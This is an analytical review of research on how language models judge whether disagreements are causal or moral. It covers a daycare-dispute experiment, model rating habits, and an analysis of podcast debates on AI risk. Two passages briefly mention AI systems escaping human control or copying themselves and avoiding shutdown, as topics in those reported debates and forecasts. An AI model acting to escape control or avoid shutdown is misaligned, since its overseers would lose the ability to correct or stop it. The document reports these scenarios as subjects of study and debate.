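| Causal condition: moral score | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.2 |
| Moral condition: causal score | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.7 |
| Moral condition: moral score | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.1 |
| Discrimination, causal scale | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.4 |
| Discrimination, moral scale | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.9 |
| Lean, causal condition | +1.93 | +2.43 | +1.9 |
| Lean, moral condition | −0.28 | +0.22 | +0.6 |

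In the moral condition, both models rate the dispute as more causal than moral, and their causal scores are higher than people's by almost the same amount (+0.50 for the shifted model and +0.44 for the flattened model). But the shifted model's causal score changes between conditions exactly as much as people's does, while the flattened model's changes only half as much. A mediator who knew about the shift could correct the shifted model by subtracting half a point from each of its causal scores. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the flattened model, because its causal scores are too high in the moral condition but about right in the other.

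On the causal scale, a model's discrimination minus people's discrimination equals the model's level gap in the causal condition minus its level gap in the moral condition. So if GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people in the causal condition and overestimated causal disagreement only in the moral condition, they must have discriminated less sharply than people on that scale. If they overestimated it by the same amount in both conditions, they discriminated as sharply as people did. Either case is consistent with the finding that the models could reliably tell the conditions apart.

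### Three possible standards

Researchers could compare a model's diagnosis with the source of disagreement that the writers intended, with the average human rating, or with the real reasons the parties disagree. The same score can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another.

The writers intended the managers in the moral condition to disagree about obligation and fairness. By that standard, people also overestimated causal disagreement, rating it 3.26 on average. A model with a causal score of 2.3 would have a level gap of nearly a full point and look like a poor judge compared with people, even though it would be closer to what the writers intended. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave higher causal scores than people did, so their scores look worse when measured against the writers' intention than against people. That intention implies only that the causal score should be low, not whether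 it should be 1 or 2.5.

The human average is not very precise. The standard deviations reported by Koçak and colleagues imply a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0 to 3.5 for the causal score in the moral condition, and about 3.3 to 3.8 for the moral score. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between a model's score and the human average could therefore come from which 56 people happened to read that version. The raters also disagreed a lot with each other, so a model could differ from the average and still score similarly to many individual people. If the raters' scores followed a normal curve, about three in ten gave a causal score at least as high as the shifted model's 3.76.

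Training the raters might not produce a firm standard either. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* tested how well ChatGPT labels moral language in 2,983 social media posts. It notes that even trained human annotators vary significantly on this task, because people often only imply their values and short posts give little context. The managers' conversation is shorter than many such posts.

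*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, argues more generally that evaluations of models' moral competence may be inadequate because they focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. The paper is about moral reasoning, but its objection also applies to diagnosing disputes, since a model could match the human average using a method that would fail in the next conversation.

A mediator wants to know why the parties really disagree. The daycare test cannot measure whether a model identifies the real reason, because its managers are invented. With real people, a model that always agreed with a panel of human observers would still be wrong whenever the panel was.

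### What the managers actually say

The comparison also depends on whether the conversations show what their writers intended, and a close reading raises doubts about both versions.

In the causal version, read literally, the managers mention different consequences but do not disagree about any of them. Wilson could accept the point about legal liability, and Smith the point about absenteeism, without either changing position. They might differ only in how much they mind legal risk compared with absenteeism, which would be a difference in moral codes in the broad sense that includes profit. Koçak and colleagues' diagram of a causal disagreement is much clearer, because one person believes a daycare center would support parents and the other does not.

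The more natural reading is probably that both managers care about the company's finances but disagree about the center's overall effect on them, which would be a causal disagreement. Most readers evidently took it that way, but the rating items made this easier, because two people "expect different consequences" even if each has just thought of a different one and they would agree about both after a brief discussion.

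In the moral version, Smith objects to using company funds for a project that "will only benefit some of the employees". This fairness objection rests on a factual prediction that Wilson never accepts. Wilson might think that employees without children would benefit too, because they would spend less time covering for absent colleagues. The managers would then have different causal codes as well as different moral ones. In Koçak and colleagues' diagram of a moral disagreement, by contrast, both people believe that the center would relieve only parents.

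Some causal attribution in the moral condition may therefore be correct, though it is hard to say how much. The direct benefits of a daycare center go to parents, and Wilson's remark that the company should act like a family suggests a willingness to help some members at the expense of others. A rater could reasonably suspect a disagreement about who benefits, but nothing in the exchange suggests that this is the main disagreement. A causal score near the middle of the scale seems defensible, but one well above the moral score does not.

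This reading could justify part of the models' causal over-attribution. It might also help explain why GPT-4 over-attributed causal disagreement most on the proximate scale. Those items ask about the consequences of this particular center, so a rater who had noticed Smith's prediction would have more reason to agree with them. But this reading does not explain why the models rated moral disagreement lower than people did, because a complaint about fairness can contain a factual premise without the managers' values conflicting any less.

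### Repeated runs and human variation

Researchers often ask a model the same question many times and treat each answer as a different participant's, but the answers usually vary far less than people's do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of short moral scenarios with GPT-4o-mini's, where negative ratings mean immoral. For a scenario in which a man stops his wife from leaving home or seeing others, people's ratings averaged −3 with a standard deviation of 1.65, while the model's averaged −3.98 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

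If a model's answers to the two daycare conversations varied this little, a difference of 0.02 points would be significant at the 0.001 level with 100 runs of each conversation, even though it would be too small to matter to a mediator.

A model can give consistent answers to a question on which people disagree. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* includes a dilemma about handing an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees. About 30% of participants gave this the lowest of seven ratings, while 33% chose one of the top three. ChatGPT gave it a 2 every time.

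In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models rate each of 144 moral scenarios 500 times and compared the answers with those of 727 Americans. Repeated runs were among the worst ways to predict how widely people's answers would spread. The models generally did better when asked to estimate the average and standard deviation of people's answers, or the share of people who would choose each rating. So a model may have useful information about human disagreement that does not show up in its own repeated answers. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know how people would diagnose the managers' dispute should ask the model to estimate people's diagnoses, not to give its own.

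### Different ways of using a scale

A model's ratings may rise and fall with people's from case to case but still be quite different from them. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the ratings of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

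The two results are compatible because a correlation does not measure level. If a model's ratings were all one point higher than the human ratings, or twice as far from the midpoint, the correlation would still be perfect. Discrimination in the daycare study is similarly insensitive to level, so a model can discriminate as well as people do and still have a large level gap.

The researchers also found that one model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the average human ratings had 57 different values. This difference is probably less meaningful than it looks, because an average of hundreds of people's ratings can fall anywhere between two points on a scale, whereas a single rater tends to choose round numbers.

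Dillion and colleagues give reasons to be careful with a count such as 52 out of 60. When they repeatedly split their human participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings for a scenario differed by 0.23 points on a nine-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant every time. The gap between a model and a human sample should therefore be compared with the gap between two human samples, not only with zero.

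GPT-5 did fairly well in the same study. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 and were, on average, neither higher nor lower than theirs. But the matching averages do not show that GPT-5 avoids the exaggeration that Grizzard and colleagues found, because ratings that are too high for good actions and too low for bad ones cancel out. Its mean squared error was 1.00, so its ratings typically missed people's by about a point, much more than differences between human samples would explain.

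Three habits that models might have when using rating scales don't fit the result of the daycare study. The first, which is common, is to rate everything higher than people do. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, for example, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave median total scores of 19, 18 and 18 to material that human experts scored at 16. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had done this, their moral scores would have been higher than people's too, but they were lower. The second habit is exaggeration, which would also have raised the moral score, because people's score of 3.54 was already above the midpoint of 3. The third is caution, or staying close to the midpoint, which would have lowered the moral score but would also have lowered the causal score, which was 3.26 for people.

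A model could produce both departures by keeping its scores close to a number between 3.26 and 3.54. In the causal condition, it would then also have given a lower causal score and a higher moral score than people did. Koçak and colleagues do not mention this pattern in their summary of the results. Scale use may have affected the size of the level gaps, but its simplest forms do not explain their direction.

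### The format of the question

A model's answer may depend on the format of the question as well as its content. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

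The researchers first altered the dilemmas without changing the underlying conflict and collected 129,156 judgments. Small edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is about what one would expect from chance, since the models' verdicts varied across three identical runs in 8.3% of cases on average. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

They then varied the format of the task on a smaller sample of 1,200 original and altered dilemmas. The standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. On the unaltered dilemmas in this sample, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate text that sets out a model's task, changed 22.5%. Across the whole sample, any two of these three formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Models designed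 to reason at length before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

These percentages probably overstate how often format matters in ordinary cases. The smaller sample had equal numbers of dilemmas from each of the four kinds of verdict, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. A sample with more unstable cases would also show more chance variation, but chance can hardly explain GPT-4.1's results. It changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions were moved, although it had given the same verdict in all three identical runs for 96.1% of the dilemmas in the full set.

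Blaming someone in a story is a different task from rating the source of a disagreement, so the same percentages may not apply. The finding is still relevant to the daycare study, where people had to explain the dispute in their own words before they saw any rating items. A model that rated the managers immediately would be doing a somewhat different task, which could explain part of any gap in level between its ratings and people's. The numbering of the answers could also distort the model's scores. People marked 1 for "strongly agree" and 5 for "strongly disagree", and the researchers reversed the numbers afterwards. If a model sometimes took 5 to mean strong agreement, its average scores would move toward the midpoint.

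### One dispute is a sample of one

More raters or more runs would make the averages for the daycare conversation more precise, but they would not show how a model diagnoses other disputes. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered the dilemmas in their study, verdicts that blamed everyone changed 50.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. A researcher who had tested a single dilemma could have concluded that models are very fragile or very stable, depending on the dilemma.

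A comparison with human raters can give a different result when a scenario changes only slightly. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 scenarios by altering a few words, or sometimes one letter. When someone cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", people's average rating was −2.94 and GPT-4o-mini's was −3.9. When the purpose was "to shave him", people's average rose to 0.48, but the model's rose only to −3.82. Dillion and colleagues object that several of the new scenarios are too odd to test anything, such as one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the beard scenario, because shaving someone is not odd.

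Agreement with people fell much less on Dillion and colleagues' own rewritten scenarios. Their four models' correlations with people were 0.97 to 0.98 on the original scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones, and the average size of the models' errors did not increase significantly. Agreement with people may therefore carry over to new cases fairly well in general but still fail badly in a few. We can't tell from the managers' conversation alone whether it is a typical case for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or one of the exceptions.

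## What do newer models find when they analyze real arguments?

In *Why They Disagree*, posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak and colleagues used models newer than GPT-4 to analyze many real arguments rather than a single invented conversation. The arguments were about the risks of AI and came from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews mostly about science and technology. The models traced disputes over existential risk and jobs mainly to causal claims and forecasts, and much less often to values.

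This finding may be correct. But a tool that labeled disagreements causal too often, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, would have produced a similar result. The two possibilities are harder to tell apart here because real arguments have no intended answer.

### From interviews to root divergences

The material covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. At each step of the analysis, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude do the same task separately. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compares their outputs with the source and produces the final version, which may be one model's answer, a combination of the two or a new answer.

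The models begin by summarizing what each guest said about AI's risks, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation and all other topics. From the summary they extract each of the guest's conclusions and its supporting premises, of which there are usually four to seven. They assign each premise to one of the paper's five types, from definitions to evaluations, and mark whether the guest stated it or left it implicit. Forecasts and causal claims are hard to distinguish. For example, "AI will create new jobs" counts as a forecast, while "automation displaces people" counts as a causal claim.

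The models then sort the conclusions by topic and mark each as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues studied three topics more closely: existential risk, jobs, and relationship risk, meaning AI's effects on human relationships. On each topic, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, so most pairs involve people who never debated each other.

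A pair stays in the analysis only if no one could consistently hold both conclusions. In these pairs, the models identify divergences, which are incompatible claims about the same point, and classify each as one of the five types. They mark a divergence as derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and as root otherwise.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his pessimism about controlling AI. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run, because nobody can guarantee that it will stay safe forever.

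The models extracted 15 premises from LeCun and eight from Yampolskiy. LeCun argues, for instance, that engineers made turbojets safe by refining them over decades, and that well-behaved AI systems could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that a system that can modify itself could escape any guarantee.

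The models found seven divergences between these arguments and classified three as roots. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether good AI systems could make the failures of bad ones recoverable. The third is a factual question about whether the historical pattern of people developing countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second chance. The other four divergences, including one over whether the turbojet is the right comparison, depend on the forecast. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men do not disagree about values, since both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

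LeCun and Yampolskiy surely both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they could still disagree about values. None of the 23 premises is evaluative, so the models had no stated or recovered values to compare. The two conclusions are also less clearly opposed than they look, because someone could accept that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and still call the risk manageable, as most people do with aircraft. Whether that is reasonable when the risk is extinction depends partly on how much risk a person will accept in return for the benefits of AI, which is a question of values. LeCun and Yampolskiy may well agree about that too, but their extracted arguments don't show it.

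The types are also somewhat arbitrary. Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance appears in two of the three roots. The models called the conflict causal when they set this premise against LeCun's claim about good AI systems, and factual when they set it against his claim about history.

### What the three debates turn on

To see whether speakers disagree about some types of premise more than others, Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the roots with a baseline, its share of all the premises in the two arguments. If 29% of the premises in a pair of arguments are causal, and speakers are equally likely to disagree about any premise, then about 29% of the roots should be causal too. The table gives each type's average share of the roots, with the baseline in parentheses.

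| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationship risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Present fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Causal roots exceed their baseline in all three debates. Evaluative roots are below their baseline for existential risk and jobs, but slightly above it for relationship risk. Koçak and colleagues illustrate the relationship risk debate with Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda reports that most conversations with her company's chatbot make users feel better. Huberman doesn't dispute this, but he values human company and thinks replacing it with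 AI is undesirable.

The evaluative excess for relationship risk is 4.0 percentage points among roots, which is not statistically significant. The debate has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and each can appear in many pairs, so a few unusual speakers could shift the result considerably. To account for this, the researchers repeatedly redrew the sets of conclusions at random and recalculated the shares, which gave a 95% confidence interval of −8.8 to +17.2 points. The 7.8-point excess in their main text counts all divergences, not only roots, and is not significant either.

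The choice between counting roots and counting all divergences matters more for existential risk. Evaluative conflicts are 5.4 points below their baseline among roots but only 0.5 points below it among all divergences, which is well within chance. Koçak and colleagues say that their conclusions about existential risk hold either way. The causal and forecast results do, but the evaluative one does not. The models identified about as many value conflicts as the baseline predicts, then classified a disproportionate number of them as derivative. For jobs, counting all divergences shrinks the causal excess from 8.7 points to 4.0, which is no longer significant, but evaluative conflicts stay clearly below their baseline.

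The claim that values play an unusually small part in the dispute over existential risk depends on the models' judgment that many value conflicts are derivative, meaning they would disappear if the speakers settled something else. Stevenson thought one usually can't make this judgment at the start of an argument. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both matched the final classification of a divergence as root or derivative only 72.5% of the time.

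### Could a causal tilt explain the result?

If the models mislabeled half of the evaluative roots in each debate as causal, the true shares of evaluative and causal roots would be quite different from the reported ones.

| | Reported causal | Reported evaluative | Corrected causal | Corrected evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% | 11.1% | 29.0% | 22.2% |
| Jobs | 37.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% | 13.4% |
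| Relationship risk | 42.3% | 29.6% | 12.7% | 59.2% |

The assumption of one half is invented, but it shows which findings are vulnerable. The absolute shares change a lot. The debate about relationship risk goes from having more causal than evaluative roots to being mostly about values. The three causal shares, which were all around 40%, are also no longer similar, so a uniform tilt could hide a real difference between the debates.

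The order of the evaluative shares is more reliable than their sizes. The evaluative share for relationship risk is about 2.7 times that for existential risk, both before and after the correction. Mislabeling the same fraction of value conflicts in both categories could not create this difference, and would make the gap in percentage points look smaller than it is.

For existential risk and jobs, even the broad conclusion is fairly resistant to this sort of error. Causal claims and forecasts together make up about 66% of the roots for existential risk. Evaluative roots would be equally common only if the models had mislabeled about 71% of them as causal claims or forecasts. For jobs, the models would have had to mislabel about 85%. Errors that large are possible, but they would be far worse than any the daycare study established for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

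The comparison with the baseline also partly protects against bias in the models' labels, because the same models label the premises. If they tend to read evaluations as causal claims, the causal baseline rises along with the causal share of roots. But they could label premises well and still favor causal explanations when they decide what a conflict is about, and the comparison would not correct for that.

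In the pairs that Koçak and colleagues print in full, the models' possible errors go in both directions. Each of the three divergences between Kuyda and Huberman sets one of Kuyda's causal premises against one of Huberman's evaluative premises. The models classified all three divergences as evaluative, which would be unlikely if they were strongly biased toward the causal label.

Another pair suggests the opposite. The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes AI systems designed to capture human intimacy as psychological and social weapons of mass destruction. The models labeled both this premise and its conflict with Mark Zuckerberg's vision of AI colleagues as factual. Yet Harari's phrase condemns these systems as well as describing them. The researchers concede that these are facts "of a particular kind". One could as easily call the dispute evaluative, in which case the models have undercounted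 values even for relationship risk.

The tilt may also vary between debates. Huberman says outright that he prefers human interaction, while a guest who discusses extinction rarely says that it would be bad. If models recognize stated values more reliably than unstated ones, they would find more evaluative conflict in the relationship debate even if both debates contained the same amount. This error could explain the contrast between the debates, which a uniform tilt cannot.

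The contrast is statistically uncertain as well. Evaluative roots exceed their baseline by 9.4 points more for relationship risk than for existential risk. If the two debates are treated as independent samples, the standard errors that Koçak and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval for this difference from about −4 to +22. The difference for forecasts is much clearer. They exceed their baseline by 16.3 points more for existential risk than for relationship risk, with an interval from about 8 to 25. So the evidence that the relationship debate is less about predictions is stronger than the evidence that it is more about values.

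A more basic problem is that the models never assign a type to some value disagreements. Pairs of conclusions that differ only in emphasis do not count as disagreements, because one person could hold both. But people may emphasize different things because they care about different things. For example, one guest might stress that AI companions comfort lonely people, while another stresses that companies can exploit such attachments. Both may accept both claims and still disagree about whether companions are worth having.

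Requiring incompatible conclusions removed 18% of the pairs for existential risk, 63% for jobs and 74% for relationship risk. Koçak and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that the two sides in the relationship debate often make claims about different things. That is probably part of the explanation, but differences in priorities would also produce a high figure, and the table of roots omits those differences.

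### Unstated values and the adversarial collaboration

Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that an analysis of text could mistake silence about values for agreement. One of their two replies is that their models reconstruct implicit premises by inferring what an argument needs in order to make sense. In the whole corpus, 42.5% of the evaluative premises were implicit, so the models supplied many values that speakers had not stated.

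This shows that the models looked for unstated values, but it doesn't show how many they missed. Reconstructing an argument also adds only the premises that the stated argument seems to need. LeCun's conclusion that the risks are manageable follows well enough from his claims about engineering, so his argument didn't need a premise about how much risk is tolerable. The models also worked from summaries, which were meant to include a guest's ethical beliefs only where the guest had used them to support a view about AI. The summaries may therefore have omitted values that came up elsewhere in a three-hour conversation.

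The other reply is that experts who debated each other reached the same diagnosis without a language model. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were skeptical. Most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, debated and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

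The skeptics and the worried participants hardly converged. The median skeptic began with a 0.10% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 0.12%, while the median worried participant went from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to different expectations about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

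These are all disagreements about what will happen. No language model produced the diagnosis, so a model's tendency to favor causal diagnoses can't explain it. There is also some direct evidence that the groups shared values. Many skeptics found even their own low risk estimates worrying, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

But the project was unlikely to find disagreements about anything other than predictions. Rosenberg and colleagues selected participants because they gave very different probabilities, and the project's central question was itself a forecast. They then asked the participants to find "cruxes", events whose occurrence or absence would most change that forecast. Two people who both put the risk at 5% but disagreed about how much economic growth to give up to reduce it would have counted as agreeing. The project therefore supports the claim that experts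 make different predictions about AI, but it is weaker evidence that they rarely disagree about values. It also did not cover jobs or relationships in the way the podcast study did.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that don't fit neatly into either category. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments, while the worried group gave such arguments more weight. A similar dispute appears in the podcast study. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, describes a specific way an AI system might escape human control. The models classified testability as a factual root of the disagreement. But when the models used a label outside the five types, Koçak and colleagues counted disputes about whether evidence or methods justify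 a belief as evaluative. They acknowledge that their five types do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as a good reason.

Predictive disagreements can also be hard to settle. One of the best cruxes in the collaboration was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant.

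### What human reviewers checked

The best way to rule out a causal tilt would be to have people label the same divergences independently, but the human validation that Koçak and colleagues report covers an earlier step, the extraction of conclusions and arguments. Two doctoral students extracted these from 30 summaries on their own, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. One or both had reservations about 4 of 200 chains in the output from June 2026, compared with 11 of 109 in the output from November 2025. Neither found any invented content in the June output.

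This is good evidence that the extracted arguments are faithful to the summaries. It doesn't show whether the summaries kept everything relevant from the interviews, because the students did not start from the transcripts. It also doesn't show whether the models assigned the right type to each divergence or correctly separated roots from derivatives. The appendix reports no human check of either judgment beyond the researchers' corrections to 31 irregular labels out of 21,524.

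The appendix does report how often the models agreed on type. When DeepSeek and Claude identified the same conflict, they gave it the same type in 83% to 87% of cases, depending on the debate. This suggests little random error, but the models could still share a bias, such as a tendency to read value conflicts as causal. The researchers could also have missed such a bias when improving their instructions, because they looked for problems by reading cases in which the two models differed.

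*From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), a study of disinformation, shows that models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. Two groups of model raters and a group of people judged whether sets of texts expressed a common narrative. Agreement between the two groups of models was 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between models and people was only 0.53 to 0.64. This task is quite different from classifying disagreements, so the numbers don't carry over to the podcast study, but they do show why that study's 83% to 87% agreement is no substitute for human labels.

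### TruthSplit and other classifiers

*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts a text's claims and premises and has a language model interpret them from up to three worldviews, such as libertarian, communist or religious-conservative. The tool then sorts the conflicts between these interpretations into four kinds: conflicting values, different definitions, different assumptions, and different priorities among shared values.

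The priorities category would cover the two guests who agree about what AI companions do but disagree about whether they are worth having. The assumptions category is less helpful here because it includes both empirical and normative assumptions. If one worldview assumes that a basic income would discourage work and another assumes that people have a right to one, the tool could list both as assumptions, although the first is a causal belief and the second a moral one.

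TruthSplit also can't serve as a check on the podcast study, because it keeps an argument's premises fixed and changes only the worldview, so most of the disagreement it finds will come from differences in values and principles. Its worldviews are profiles that the researchers wrote, not the opinions of particular people. A real libertarian and a real social democrat might agree that reducing poverty is important but disagree about whether a basic income would do it.

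Stieger and colleagues had three philosophy students and 52 other participants from academic backgrounds evaluate the tool. On average, the philosophy students rated the clarity of its divergence analysis 4.33 out of 5, and the other participants rated it 4.07. These ratings show that people found the explanations understandable, but the researchers leave testing whether they are correct to future work. Even experts may find correctness hard to judge. When the three philosophy students rated how important various ideological dimensions were to each worldview, their ratings differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale in 39% of cases.

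A search for other systems from 2025 and 2026 found none that labels disputes as factual or evaluative and reports its accuracy against human labels. The closest work covers other classification tasks. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models labeled the legal philosophy behind court opinions and their dissents. Every model's labels agreed more with those of human annotators when it received the opinion and dissent together, as the annotators had, than when it received them separately. This mildly supports Koçak and colleagues' approach of comparing two arguments side by side, though their models first extract each speaker's premises from that speaker's interview alone.

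*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators on a range of labeling tasks. In the more reliable studies, the models agreed with a third person about 89% of the time when two other people had given the text the same label, but only 66% of the time when those two had disagreed. Much of the disagreement between models and people therefore seems to come from texts that people also find ambiguous. Harari's remark about weapons of mass destruction is probably such a text, and without human labels we can't tell how many of the other 21,500 divergences are like it.

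## Why might a model favor causal explanations?

No study found so far tests why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 identified more causal disagreement and less moral disagreement than people did in the managers' argument about fairness. Researchers have studied several weaknesses in language models that could produce this pattern, but with other tasks and mostly newer models. Any link between these weaknesses and the daycare result is therefore an inference.

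Raters score causal and moral disagreement separately, so a full explanation has to cover both ratings. If a model misses the moral side of a conversation, that explains why it gives a low moral score, but not why it gives a high causal one. The explanation should also fit the finding by Koçak and colleagues that GPT-4's tendency was strongest on the proximate scale, whose items name the daycare center.

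A model might treat moral and causal disagreement as competing explanations, so that anything that lowers one score raises the other. Participants in the original study had to name "the root cause" of the dispute, in the singular, before they saw the rating items. A model given the same question might settle on one cause and rate every item to fit it. Its causal and moral scores should then move in opposite directions from one run to the next.

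### Moral words and implied values

A model might recognize moral disagreement mainly by words such as "duty" and "unjust", and miss values that speakers only imply. The best evidence comes from *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), which collects German passages that use a moral value to support a demand. The demand is often implicit. One writer observes that women still earn less than men even though the constitution guarantees equality, and leaves readers to infer that women should earn the same.

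Recognizing these moral appeals takes more than spotting moral words. A description of research on child poverty mentions a moral issue but contains no demand. Becker and colleagues had five people judge 150 passages and compared their answers with those of five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each under seven different prompts. When the models identified a moral appeal that most of the people did not, a common reason was that the passage used a word such as "responsibility" neutrally. When the models missed an appeal, they had usually overlooked the demand, especially if it was implicit. The researchers conclude that models rely on surface cues, while people, especially experts, recognize more of what a text implies.

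But the models in the corpus study classified 59% of the passages as moral appeals, compared with an average of 38% for the experts and 23% to 24% for the student assistants. In the corpus's own labels, which the researchers settled on after several rounds of review, the figure is 49%. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had erred in the same direction, they would have rated moral disagreement higher than people did. The models in the corpus study were also good at putting implicit demands into words. Two annotators gave the models' versions an average of 4.27 out of 5 for accuracy, with no notable difference between implicit and explicit demands.

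The daycare conversation doesn't fit this explanation well either, because its moral words are explicit. Wilson calls the center "the right thing to do", and Smith does not think it is fair. Wilson appeals to the duties of a family and Smith to equal treatment, but neither rejects the other's value or says how the two conflict. A model could identify both appeals and still miss the conflict. Becker and colleagues report that models sometimes missed a link between a value and a demand in different sentences, but this was one of the less frequent errors.

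If reliance on moral words explains the daycare result, the gap between models and people should widen when the managers make the same points without those words. For example, Smith might say only that most of the staff would get nothing out of the center. The corpus is not much help in predicting how models would do with such a sentence, because every passage in it contains at least one of the about 3,000 words that Becker and colleagues searched for as possible indicators of morality.

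### Moral points among practical details

Models may also overlook a moral point when practical details surround it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models and a group of ordinary people wrote short moral analyses of 12 scenarios from earlier research. Other people then compared the answers in pairs and judged, among other things, which better identified the morally important features. Four of the six models did significantly better than the human writers on that question, and none did significantly worse.

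The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios. The researchers removed morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. This time three models did significantly worse than people at identifying the morally important features, and none did significantly better. The differences were modest. The researchers' estimates imply that an assessor would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's about 45% and DeepSeek V3's about 47%. GPT-4o, the model in the study most closely related to GPT-4, did not differ significantly from people.

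The human standard was also unusually high. For each scenario, Kilov and colleagues compared the models with only the best of several human answers, chosen partly for its extensive and persuasive moral justifications. Because the new scenarios differed from the old ones in several ways at once, it is hard to say whether the models did worse because of the irrelevant details, the missing moral words or not having seen these scenarios in training.

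Newer models seem to have less trouble with irrelevant detail. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), a much larger successor to *Discerning What Matters*, uses 1,000 cases and finds that models pick out substantially the same moral features with and without added noise. Seth Lazar, one of Kilov's coauthors, describes what appears to be the same test in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He says the distractions, which included irrelevant details and a surrounding chat transcript, threw off a very small model but not the capable ones. He adds that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones.

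The managers' conversation is only a few lines long, and Smith's complaint about fairness comes last, where a reader would be most likely to notice it. If this weakness matters for diagnosing disputes, it should appear mainly in long transcripts, where one remark about fairness might come after twenty minutes of talk about budgets and floor space. Even there, it would explain low moral scores but not high causal ones.

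### Shared machinery for different judgments

A third possibility is that models represent moral judgments with the same internal mechanisms they use for every other kind of evaluation. A model might then represent that Smith thinks the center is a bad idea, but not that the objection is moral.

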